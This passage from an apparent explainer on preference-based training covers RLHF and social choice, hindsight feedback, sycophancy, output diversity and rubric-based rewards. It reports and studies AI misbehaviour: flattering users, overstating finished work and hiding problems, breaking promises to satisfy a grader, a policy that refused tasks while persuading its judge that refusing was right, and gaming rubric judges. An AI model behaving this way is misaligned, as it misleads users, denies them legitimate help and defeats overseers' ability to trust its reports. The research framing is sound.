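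| Nash learning | β/2 | β/2 |
| RLHF | At least β, and at most of order β² | Can grow exponentially with β, or without any bound |

Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee, whatever the starting model and however far the policy is allowed to move from it. RLHF's guarantee is at most about half as good when there is no limit on that movement. With a KL limit, RLHF's distortion can be exponential in β, or even unlimited if the two responses in a comparison are not drawn independently. Direct preference optimisation has the same bounds as RLHF in this analysis.

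These are worst cases over all possible populations, and a method with a poor guarantee may do well with the people it actually serves.

### In defence of RLHF

Haghtalab also co-wrote a reply to the harshest of these results. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026), whose subtitle describes RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner", shows that the exponential distortion comes from a mismatch between the responses that people compared and those that the starting model tends to write.

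The colour example shows why a mismatch matters. Red's lead over blue comes entirely from votes against green. If the starting model almost never answers "green", those votes have little bearing on the choice the policy has to make, but they still decide which answer gets the higher reward.

Oko and colleagues study a version of RLHF that limits how large rewards can become. Over a representative range of KL penalties, its distortion grows roughly in proportion to βB, where B limits the mismatch between two sets of responses. If no response is more than eight times as likely in one set as in the other, B can be log 8, or about 2.1. Without a mismatch, the distortion grows only in proportion to β, which is within a constant factor of the best possible. According to the plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, RLHF does not usually break down just because users have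 diverse preferences.

This defence fits the standard recipe well because the starting model writes the responses that people compare, but it fits less well when developers reuse comparisons of other models' responses. It also applies only to average utility, so a policy can do well by this measure and still give the majority its second choice.

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) address the complaint about majorities by asking why RLHF works so well in practice when it violates almost all the basic requirements of voting theory. Their answer, as Dong and colleagues summarise it, is that RLHF follows majorities and picks a Condorcet winner if a single evaluator judges each comparison. Each comparison then counts entirely for one response, so a response's Borda score depends only on how many comparisons it wins, and a Condorcet winner wins them all.

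According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers get a similar effect by having several annotators judge each comparison and recording only the majority's verdict. In the colour example, blue then wins two contests, red wins one and green wins none, so blue gets the highest reward. However, a vote of 51 to 49 then counts as much as one of 99 to 1. When each comparison has only one evaluator, the "majority" that RLHF follows is a single person, and someone else might have answered differently.

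The practical case for RLHF is strongest when people mostly agree. If 95 per cent of readers prefer a clear explanation to a muddled one, the Borda count, majority vote and Nash learning will nearly always favour the clear one.

### Whose judgements count

Better data can solve part of the problem. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some conditions, asking each person for two comparisons instead of one reveals enough about the mix of preferences in a population to pursue almost any goal. Developers would still have to choose the goal. Suppose one response gives two people a utility of 2 each, and another gives one of them 3 and the other 1. The averages are equal, but multiplying the utilities gives the first response a score of 4 and the second a score of 3. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) treats several such goals as different ways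 of choosing from the same set of possible outcomes, including raising average utility, limiting harm to any group and discouraging people from misreporting their preferences.

No voting rule has every desirable property. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies two theorems about this to RLHF. Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule for combining people's rankings can always respect unanimous preferences, rank two options using only people's views of those two, and avoid letting one person dictate the result. The Borda count fails the second requirement, as the example with green showed. Amartya Sen proved that a rule that accepts any set of preferences and respects unanimity can guarantee at most one person the right to decide a personal matter.

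Developers can avoid some of these conflicts by training separate reward models for different groups, or adapting one to each user, instead of using a single score for everyone. Halpern and colleagues warn that this may reinforce people's existing views. It also works best when the user is the only person affected. A letter of condolence, for example, also affects the person who receives it.

All these methods require someone to decide who votes. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) describe RLHF as using some people's preferences to determine how a model behaves for everyone. Even a technical step such as removing inconsistent annotators is partly a decision about who gets a vote. In simulations by Ghafouri and colleagues, this step changed some majority verdicts on harm.

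The rankings of Ana, Bob and Carla formed a cycle because each person had one vote. If Carla is the colleague whose father has died, her opinion should arguably outweigh the other two, which would make C the best letter.

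## What failure means without a true score

A letter of condolence may have no true objective, in which case over-optimisation is undefined. Someone might conclude that training on people's preferences can't go wrong, because whatever people prefer is good by definition.

Suppose a reader chooses a letter for its charming story about the colleague's father, then learns that the model made the story up. Most readers would want to take their choice back. We can call this a failure without knowing which letter was best, because we only have to compare the reader's judgement before and after learning a fact.

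At least four standards allow such comparisons without a true score:

- Does the person still approve of the response later, when they know more?
- Does their preference survive changes to the question that shouldn't matter?
- Are the parts of the response that somebody can check correct?
- If many different responses would be acceptable, does the model still produce different ones?

Each standard can expose a failure, but together they don't rank all the possible responses, and a response can pass one and fail another.

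### Later, better-informed judgement

People usually rate advice before acting on it, so their ratings depend on what they expect to happen. The advice itself can raise those expectations. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *RLHS*, using a chatbot for an imaginary shop. The shop offered three products at a time, such as televisions. The chatbot could see a table of their features, but the customer couldn't.

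The researchers trained two versions of a small Llama model, using a larger language model to play the customers. One version learned from judgements that customers made straight after the conversation, and the other from judgements made after a simulation had shown them how their purchase turned out. The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one version or the other. Each person had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and rated the chatbot after deciding what to do. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, rated the chatbot again, and chose whether to keep the product.

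| Result with human shoppers | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' immediate ratings hardly differ. In one example, the version trained on immediate judgements told a customer that two products had 8K resolution when neither did.

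Liang and colleagues also calculated a "true utility" for each purchase from the requirement and the price, and it was higher for the version trained with hindsight. But the second rating and the returned products reveal the failure even without this calculation. Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight helps even if the simulation makes mistakes. As long as the simulation runs separately from the conversation, the chatbot can't get a better rating by making the outcome look better than it is.

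But people construct their later judgements too, and these can depend on how somebody describes the outcome and when they ask about it. Someone who follows sound advice may still regret it if they are unlucky. The shopping experiment mostly avoided this problem, because the researchers told people what to look for, and because whether a television has 8K resolution is a matter of fact. A reader might like a letter today, find it too sentimental next month and be moved by it in ten years, without learning anything new about it.

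So later judgement deserves more weight when we can say what the person has learned since, and the person agrees that it matters, but not just because time has passed. The invented story about the father meets this condition.

### Stability when the question changes

Training can turn a small effect of wording into a large difference between models. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators choose letter A over letter B with one wording of the question, but only 40 per cent do with another wording that means the same thing. The reward gap is about 0.4 points in A's favour with the first wording and about 0.4 points in B's favour with the second. With λ = 0.1, a policy that starts out writing both letters equally often will end up writing A 98 per cent of the time if the developer used the first wording, and 2 per cent of the time if the developer used the second.

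We can call either result a failure without deciding which letter is better. If the developer had used both wordings equally often, the gap would have disappeared and the policy would have kept writing both letters.

The difficulty is deciding which changes shouldn't matter. People can easily agree that survival and mortality rates give the same information, but it is less clear whether "Which letter is better?" and "Which letter would you rather receive?" are the same question. The two prompts about a nuclear reactor raised the same doubt.

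Stability is also not enough, since someone who always prefers the more flattering of two answers will pass every test of this kind.

### Parts that can be checked

Even a letter of condolence has details that are right or wrong, such as the name of the person who died. If approval rises while the model gets more of these details wrong, training has failed in that respect, whatever readers think of the rest.

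An early experiment seemed to show a related failure, in which approval rose without any improvement in correctness. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. Both tasks have right answers, so they could compare people's approval with correctness. In one version of the reading task, they used a reward model trained on the public's choices between chatbots. Evaluators, who had three minutes per question, approved the model's answers 9.4 percentage points more often after training, but the answers were hardly more accurate. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent.

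This evidence is weaker than it looked. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), examined the code and found that the reward model never received the stories. The policy was given only the first 482 tokens of stories that averaged about 5,000, which was too little to answer about 86 to 88 per cent of the questions. It could therefore learn to give answers that sounded right, but these could seldom be correct. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer language model, accuracy rose during training from 49 to 72 per cent, along with the reward.

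They also tried the newer model with the shortened stories. It learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, so the missing text may not fully explain the original result. They re-ran only one setting and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. Chandna and colleagues still accept that the general risk is real, and note that it has already appeared in products trained on user feedback.

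#### Sycophancy

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to flatter or agree too readily *sycophancy*.

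OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's explanation, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, this weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* reports that the usual evaluations and small user tests found no problem. Some experts had concerns about the model's style, but OpenAI had no test for excessive friendliness.

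A thumbs-up may accurately record what a user liked at that moment, so predicting it better would not have helped. OpenAI judged the update by particular behaviours it did not want, which a developer can test for once somebody has named them. OpenAI could not define the ideal personality in the same way. Its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that, with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference".

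Sycophancy extends beyond one faulty update. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The Decoder describes a case in which someone hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was all right. The top-voted reply on Reddit was that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

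In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. Participants still rated the sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use the model again, so a reward based on their ratings would encourage sycophancy.

Researchers can count how often a model affirms its users, but the count doesn't show how often it should. The human replies are a useful comparison, though strangers on Reddit may be blunter than a good adviser. The standard also doesn't cover the parts of a response that nobody can check, such as whether a factually correct letter is cold.

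#### Overselling

Long tasks are often partly checkable, and a model can gain approval by overstating how much it has done. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt reports that models often skip the harder parts of a large task, play down problems and then say they have finished. When Greenblatt asked a model whether it had followed all the instructions, it usually admitted right away that it hadn't. Having a second model review the work helped, but a misleading write-up sometimes convinced the reviewer too.

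Greenblatt's impression is that models are improving faster at making their work look good than at doing it well, especially where the work is hard to check. This is one researcher's experience, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced with newer models. Greenblatt also gave the models unusually difficult tasks and let them work alone for long periods, and expects the problem to be much rarer in ordinary programming. Greenblatt gave about a 70 per cent chance that these particular behaviours would be greatly reduced within a year, but predicted that similar ones would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree.

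#### Pleasing the grader

Greenblatt suspects that the main cause is how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during training. A model trained this way might learn to pursue the grader's approval in general. This is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, such a model behaves the same as one that does what they intend.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that included no safety training, and trained copies of each on invented documents. Some copies read that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and others read the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

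| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version's honesty depended far more on what it had learned about the grader. These versions were not the o3 that OpenAI released, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others.

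Whether the model kept its promise can be checked, but Højmark and colleagues also used disagreements about coding style that have no correct answer, such as whether to write a loop or a more compact expression. They could still see whose preference the model followed, and across 14 coding evaluations it increasingly followed the grader's. A developer could run the same kind of test on letters of condolence without knowing what makes a good one.

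### Whether variety survives

Suppose ten colleagues each ask a chatbot for a condolence letter to the same person. Each likes the letter and sends it, and the recipient opens ten letters with almost the same wording. An annotator who compared two letters at a time could easily have missed this problem.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, looked for this kind of sameness by giving 100 open-ended requests to 25 models, 50 times each, and comparing the responses using embeddings. For 79 per cent of model-request pairs, the average similarity between the model's responses exceeded 0.8, where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. Responses from different models were also alike, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

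Answers to the same request share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ, so some similarity is expected. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that 20 to 32 per cent of pairs with clearly different ideas also exceeded 0.8 similarity. Pairs in the original study exceeded it two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't explain the whole effect. Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5 per cent of the 750 responses compared it to a river. But responses about time were among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and changing the prompt reliably increased the measured variety.

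Neither study measured how varied people's answers to the same requests would be. *We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) compared people and models on standard creativity tests and found that models' answers resembled one another much more than people's did. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) also found that 20 leading models produced less variety than human writers, and that larger models often produced less than smaller ones from the same family.

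The trend over time is less certain. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. When the task was to invent unusual uses for everyday objects, the average distance between models from different companies, measured as 1 minus similarity, fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On requests from real users, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Each model answered each request once, so the results show that models grew more alike, but not whether each one repeats itself more.

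#### Which variety is worth keeping?

If a model gives sixteen different wrong answers to a sum, its answers are varied, but that variety isn't worth preserving. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) separated the loss of errors from the loss of good alternatives. They followed an open model, Olmo 3, through two versions of its later training. The finished models kept only 38 and 34 per cent of the original model's variety in meaning.

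On tasks with checkable answers, the researchers repeated the measurement using only correct responses. On one set of coding problems, less than 10 per cent of the lost variety was among correct responses, and the rest came from removing mistakes. On instructions with checkable requirements, 83 per cent of the loss was among correct responses.

Nobody can make that separation on tasks without a right answer, and the loss matters most on these tasks. On prompts from PRISM, many of which concern contested values, one version lost 78 per cent of its variety. In creative writing, the original model's sixteen stories per prompt amounted to about seven distinct ones, while the finished models' sixteen amounted to fewer than three. A language model judging the stories still chose the finished models' work more than 97 per cent of the time. People might reasonably choose it too if they read only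 one story each.

Whoever applies this standard must therefore decide which differences are legitimate, and they can't determine that by measuring how much responses vary. Karouzos and colleagues warn that a model's responses could vary widely yet leave out whole viewpoints, or vary little and still include the viewpoints that matter.

Preference training is also only part of the cause. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) summarises research that traces some of the sameness to annotators' liking for familiar text. But one version of Olmo 3 lost 62 per cent of its variety before preference training, when it learned to imitate examples written by just two other models.

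### Changing the person who judges

A system that deals with the same people for months can also raise its score by changing what they like. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) write the reward as R_θ, where θ stands for everything about a person's state of mind that affects their judgement, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world.

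In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them and values the first one at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he values each one at 100. Three in a row therefore score −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. If doing nothing scores 0, a system that maximises the sum of Bob's satisfaction at each moment over three or more steps will convert him.

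Bob ends up satisfied. If someone asks him later, he approves of what the system did, and he may do so however they word the question. Neither his later approval nor its consistency reveals a problem, because both depend on the judgement of someone the system has changed.

Relying on Bob's original preferences would protect him in this case but cause problems in others. If Bob had been a conspiracy theorist from the start, the system would reinforce his beliefs. Carroll and colleagues also imagine a therapy chatbot whose user initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. If the chatbot were trained to satisfy those views, it would encourage the patterns, even if the user would otherwise have come to question them.

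They compare eight possible objectives and find a weakness in each:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Can reward making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores what the person wanted before the system influenced them |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can prevent people from changing their minds |
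| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping people develop better preferences than they otherwise would |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided that the system leaves the development of their preferences unchanged | May allow little beyond doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring all later effects | Can still favour influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait |
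| Privileged reward | The person in one state of mind chosen as the correct one | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | The person in every state of mind they could reach | May allow nothing except doing nothing |

Carroll and colleagues consider ordinary RLHF closest to the final reward, because annotators judge a response after reading it. A response can therefore score higher by winning them over, for example by flattering them or leaving out bad news.

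The last objective in the table, ParetoUD, accepts a policy π only if

expected reward of π under R_θ ≥ expected reward of doing nothing under R_θ, for every θ

This rules out converting Bob, since his original self objects, but it would also rule out much influence that people are glad of. Suppose the system could persuade Bob to take up running, which he hates at first and then comes to love, with the same values of −100 and 100. The mathematics is identical, but most people would see the persuasion as help. Carroll and colleagues make the general point that the numbers alone may not determine which objective is right.

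Their example of Alice shows how ordinary the problem is. For her health, she tells an assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her a burger. She may have thought it over and changed her mind, or she may just be hungry. Even if the assistant knew exactly how much she wanted each thing at each time, it would still have to decide whether to follow her earlier instruction or her later one.

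## Turning open-ended work into checkable parts

Developers now train models on many open-ended tasks by splitting the question "Is this a good response?" into smaller questions that are easier to check. For example, no program can tell whether medical advice is good, but it is easy to check whether the advice names the right dose. The list of criteria is called a *rubric* and is often written for a single prompt. Another language model, the *judge*, decides whether a response meets each criterion.

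### Scoring a medical answer

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes the example of how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq, a unit for dissolved salts) for a full correction. Correcting the acidity too quickly is risky, so the reference answer is to start with about 150 mEq.

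A language model reads the question and the reference answer and writes seven criteria, which it labels as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. Each label has a weight w. The judge then reads the policy's response and sets c to 1 for each criterion that the response meets and to 0 for the others. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

r = (w₁c₁ + … + w₇c₇) / (w₁ + … + w₇)

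The table applies the weights from Gunjal and colleagues' experiments to two invented responses. The long one shows all its working and explains the risks, but recommends 600 mEq, four times the reference dose. The short one recommends 150 mEq and adds a sentence on why a larger dose would be risky.

| Criterion | Weight | Long response, 600 mEq | Short response, 150 mEq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
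| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | Not met | Met |
| Explains why to correct only part of the problem at first | 0.7 | Met | Met |
| Shows the calculation step by step | 0.7 | Met | Not met |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Met | Not met |
| Interprets the blood test | 0.3 | Met | Not met |
| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | Met | Met |
| **Reward** | | **0.81** | **0.49** |

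The long response gets the higher reward, although following it could harm the patient.

A verifiable reward is a rubric with a single criterion that a program can check. Developers can also combine verifiable rewards with other rubrics. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which using verifiable rewards for closed problems and rubrics for open questions worked better than using either alone.

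Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model on about 20,000 medical questions and tested it on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with grading criteria written by doctors. The best version scored up to 31 per cent higher than a model whose judge had simply rated each response from 1 to 10. In the best version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating instead of using the weighted sum. This avoids fixed weights but makes the reward harder to inspect.

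HealthBench itself uses rubrics for grading, so it may favour models trained with rubrics. The gain was at most 7 per cent on a multiple-choice science test, where answers are either right or wrong.

### Giving the judge a reference answer

Part of the benefit comes from the reference answers behind the rubrics. In a second experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained models on some of HealthBench's questions and tested them on others:

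| What the judge used during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the question and response | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer alone produced nearly two-thirds of the improvement from the first row to the last.

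In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested reference answers without rubrics. They asked 11 open models to choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with people's. With a plain prompt, the models agreed with people 72.3 per cent of the time. When the models also saw an answer by a stronger model, GPT-4o, and detailed instructions for using it, agreement rose to 79.1 per cent. The instructions mattered, because earlier prompts that included a reference answer reached only 74.0 and 74.8 per cent.

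The improvement carried over to training. Shi and colleagues had two small models learn from reference answers and then judge their own responses. Models that judged with the references outscored models that judged without them by 5.3 points on one chat benchmark and 3.6 on another.

A reference answer works best when good responses have a lot in common, as in calculating a dose, where correct answers should agree. Good letters of condolence may share almost nothing, so a judge that rewards resemblance to one letter would teach the model to keep writing that letter.

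### When the judge gives credit too easily

These results show that rubrics can improve a model, but not what happens when training continues and the model starts to exploit the score. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, studied this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and distinguished two causes of failure. The judge can mark a criterion as met when it isn't, or the rubric can leave out something important.

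They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions. In each subject, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses as a panel, with the same rubrics, but were not used in training.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit the model with meeting and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members judged unmet. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent in medicine and between 19 and 28 per cent in science.

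The judges made three kinds of mistake about equally often. They gave full credit for meeting part of a criterion, credited claims that the response only implied, and accepted something merely related to what the criterion required. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of the three kinds was similar.

The panel's members matched the verdicts of human experts about as well as experts match one another, but so did the strong training judge. Some of the judge's apparent mistakes may therefore be the panel's.

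Running the panel of three models throughout training is also expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a cheaper warning sign. They had the policy write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those responses were under the same policy without the rubric. This gap stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's scores stopped rising, while the weak judge's scores kept going up.

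### When the rubric leaves something out

A better judge can't enforce a criterion that is missing from the rubric. To test for missing criteria, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare responses from before and after training in the medical run that used the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model's response on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's response on 78.4 per cent when it didn't.

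After training, the panel rated the responses more complete (5.63 out of 7, up from 4.56) but less factually accurate (4.00, down from 4.85) and less concise (2.80, down from 5.71). Their average length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

The rubrics help explain why. Criteria that reward a response for containing something carried 90.2 per cent of the weight, and those that require it to be correct or to avoid something carried 8.6 per cent. Listing the facts a response should mention is easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble. In earlier work by Gunjal and colleagues, removing the pitfall criteria from the rubrics left the trained model's score unchanged at 37.2 per cent, perhaps because the model that wrote the rubrics could not predict which mistakes to penalise.

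Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational, and they ran each training setup only once. In the comparison without a rubric, the panel still had criteria to apply, because it was instructed to value concise answers and pay special attention to accuracy. The extra errors are a problem for any reader, though someone who wants a thorough answer might not mind the extra length.

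### How the points add up

The response that recommended 600 mEq failed for another reason. Its rubric included the right dose, but the response made up the missing points on other criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests how much damage this does by keeping the criteria the same and changing only how their scores combine.

Training a small model with the usual weighted sum raised its score on HealthBench's detailed criteria from 26.6 to 32.1, but lowered its score on a separate set of criteria from 54.1 to 26.0. Doctors had agreed on this second set, which measures whether the response makes the right decision for the patient. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and met neither of the doctors' two criteria for that case, one of which was that the response should not bury its advice to seek care in a long text.

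The researchers could see the problem in the reward before any training. They edited the original model's answers to 300 medical cases and scored them again. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless rewording changed it.

Their remedy is to group related criteria and give credit for a group only if the response meets every criterion in it. For the bicarbonate question, one group might contain the dose, the reason for a partial correction and the risk of going too fast. The long response would lose all 2.6 points for that group, and its reward would fall from 0.81 to 0.51. The short response would keep its 0.49, so the dangerous long response would still score higher, but only by 0.02. Grouping reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because points from different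 groups still add up.

In the experiments, the full method also cancelled a group's credit for specified failures, such as delaying urgent care. It raised the score on the doctors' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. Language models did all the grading and sometimes disagreed. After ordinary rubric training in science, one judge without a rubric preferred the untrained model in 1.2 per cent of comparisons, while another preferred it in 90.3 per cent. In creative writing, both nearly always preferred the trained model.

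Other researchers try to make the rubric harder to exploit by changing it during training. *Rubric Dropout* ignores a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that no single trick works every time. Scores from a stronger judge on science questions fell 21.5 points from their peak without this method, and 16.4 points when about half the criteria were ignored at each step. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) adds criteria during training by comparing responses. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead looks for defects in the rubric before training starts.

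### Judges that reason

Better judges might solve part of the problem, but it is hard to tell which judges are better. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated the model gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard, much as Gao and colleagues had done with a large reward model. gpt-oss-120b scored responses from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller judges on those scores. Ordinary judges learned to give a score immediately, while reasoning judges learned to write out their reasoning first by imitating the gold judge's reasoning.

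The two types of judge agreed with the gold judge almost equally well on a fixed set of responses, but they had very different effects on training. Policies trained with ordinary judges eventually got nearly the top score from those judges, while their scores from the gold judge fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall, and a KL penalty did not prevent it. Rubrics written by the gold judge did not prevent it either, although they slightly improved the ordinary judge's agreement with the gold judge.

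The gold judge's scores for policies trained with reasoning judges kept rising, with a sharp increase after 700 to 1,000 steps. But the researchers found a problem in the policy they examined most closely, a small Llama model. In all of the roughly 100 responses they inspected, it declined the user's task and added text meant to persuade the judge that declining was right.

The gold judge still gave high scores after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against this behaviour. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for a public creative writing benchmark, where the small model scored 89.6 per cent and Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2. So the reasoning judges had passed the usual test, agreement with a stronger judge, because the stronger judge had the same weakness.

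In an ordinary training run, nobody knows in advance which weaknesses a judge has. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) therefore plants known biases in a judge to see when a policy starts to exploit one and to test methods for detecting that exploitation.

### Errors that reviewers miss

Anyone who read the Llama model's responses would have noticed the problem, but Bowkis and colleagues worry about errors that careful human readers would miss. They argue that these are the errors left in a model after training on approval.

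Suppose 70 per cent of a model's research reports are sound, 20 per cent contain an obvious error and 10 per cent contain a subtle one. Reviewers reject the reports with obvious errors and approve the rest. If approval earns a reward of 1 and λ is 0.1, training removes almost all the obvious errors, leaving about 87.5 per cent of reports sound and 12.5 per cent with subtle errors. The share of reports with errors falls from 30 to 12.5 per cent. But reviewers used to catch two in three of the faulty reports, and now they catch almost none because nearly all the remaining errors are subtle.

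The argument depends on reviewers having consistent blind spots. Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons why review could fail. AI models may make mistakes that no human would, and reviewers may not know to look for them. Models may also rely on arguments that people can't follow, or produce more research than people have time to check.

In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes. Research into whether an AI system is safe to release can't rely on this, because the direct way to test that is to release the system. Bowkis and colleagues argue their case without measuring it, and they accept that many errors in research done by current models are still fairly easy to catch.

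#### Generalisation from easier tasks

One remedy is to train on tasks that people can judge well and rely on the skill to carry over. For example, a model might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will then be good at designing new ones.

Models already write well, even though good writing has no precise definition. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people can judge writing reliably enough to train models on it directly, so this success is weak evidence about tasks that people judge badly. Researchers also can't measure whether a skill has transferred to a hard task if nobody can grade that task. They would need either a theory that predicts when skills transfer or a better way to grade the task.

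#### Scalable oversight

The other remedy, *scalable oversight*, tries to improve grading by splitting a hard judgement into easier ones. In a debate, for instance, two AI agents argue about a claim until they reach a single point that their disagreement depends on, and a person judges only that point.

This is a more ambitious version of what a rubric does. Bowkis and colleagues see two difficulties. The first is that some of the smaller questions still need expert judgement, such as how much people can learn about one model from an experiment on another. The second is that splitting the task helps only if people judge the parts more reliably than the whole.

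The results from the parts also have to be combined, and their errors may be related. Suppose ten studies each have a 50 per cent chance of missing a dangerous flaw in a model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in a thousand. If all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption, that chance could be close to 50 per cent. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods can't account well for such connections. They suggest testing new methods on questions that experts can answer but other people can't, and using the experts' answers to check whether the methods helped.

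### Who writes the criteria

That test requires experts who agree on the answers. A rubric is also most useful when people agree on what they want. If doctors agree that a response should put urgent advice first, a rubric can measure this more reliably than a single overall rating can. If the rubric contains the wrong dose, someone can check it against medical evidence and correct it.

On other questions, people disagree about the criteria themselves. For *CoVal*, an OpenAI project, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked roughly 1,000 people in 19 countries what they wanted from responses to contested prompts. Participants rated criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out moral or religious commentary unless asked for it and another was to include relevant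 Islamic context, so few responses could satisfy both.

The researchers published two versions of the rubrics. The full version keeps the conflicting criteria, with an average of 15.4 per prompt. The short version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria. For the prompt about Senegal, it leaves out the Islamic context. Hitzig and colleagues say that the short version often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

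Even the full version needs a rule for combining ratings. Hitzig and colleagues multiply a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that one person wrote and rated 8 therefore counts as much as one that 16 people rated 4 on average, because the fourth root of 16 is 2. If they multiplied by the number of people instead, the second criterion would count eight times as much as the first. They describe their rule as one possible choice, not necessarily the best.
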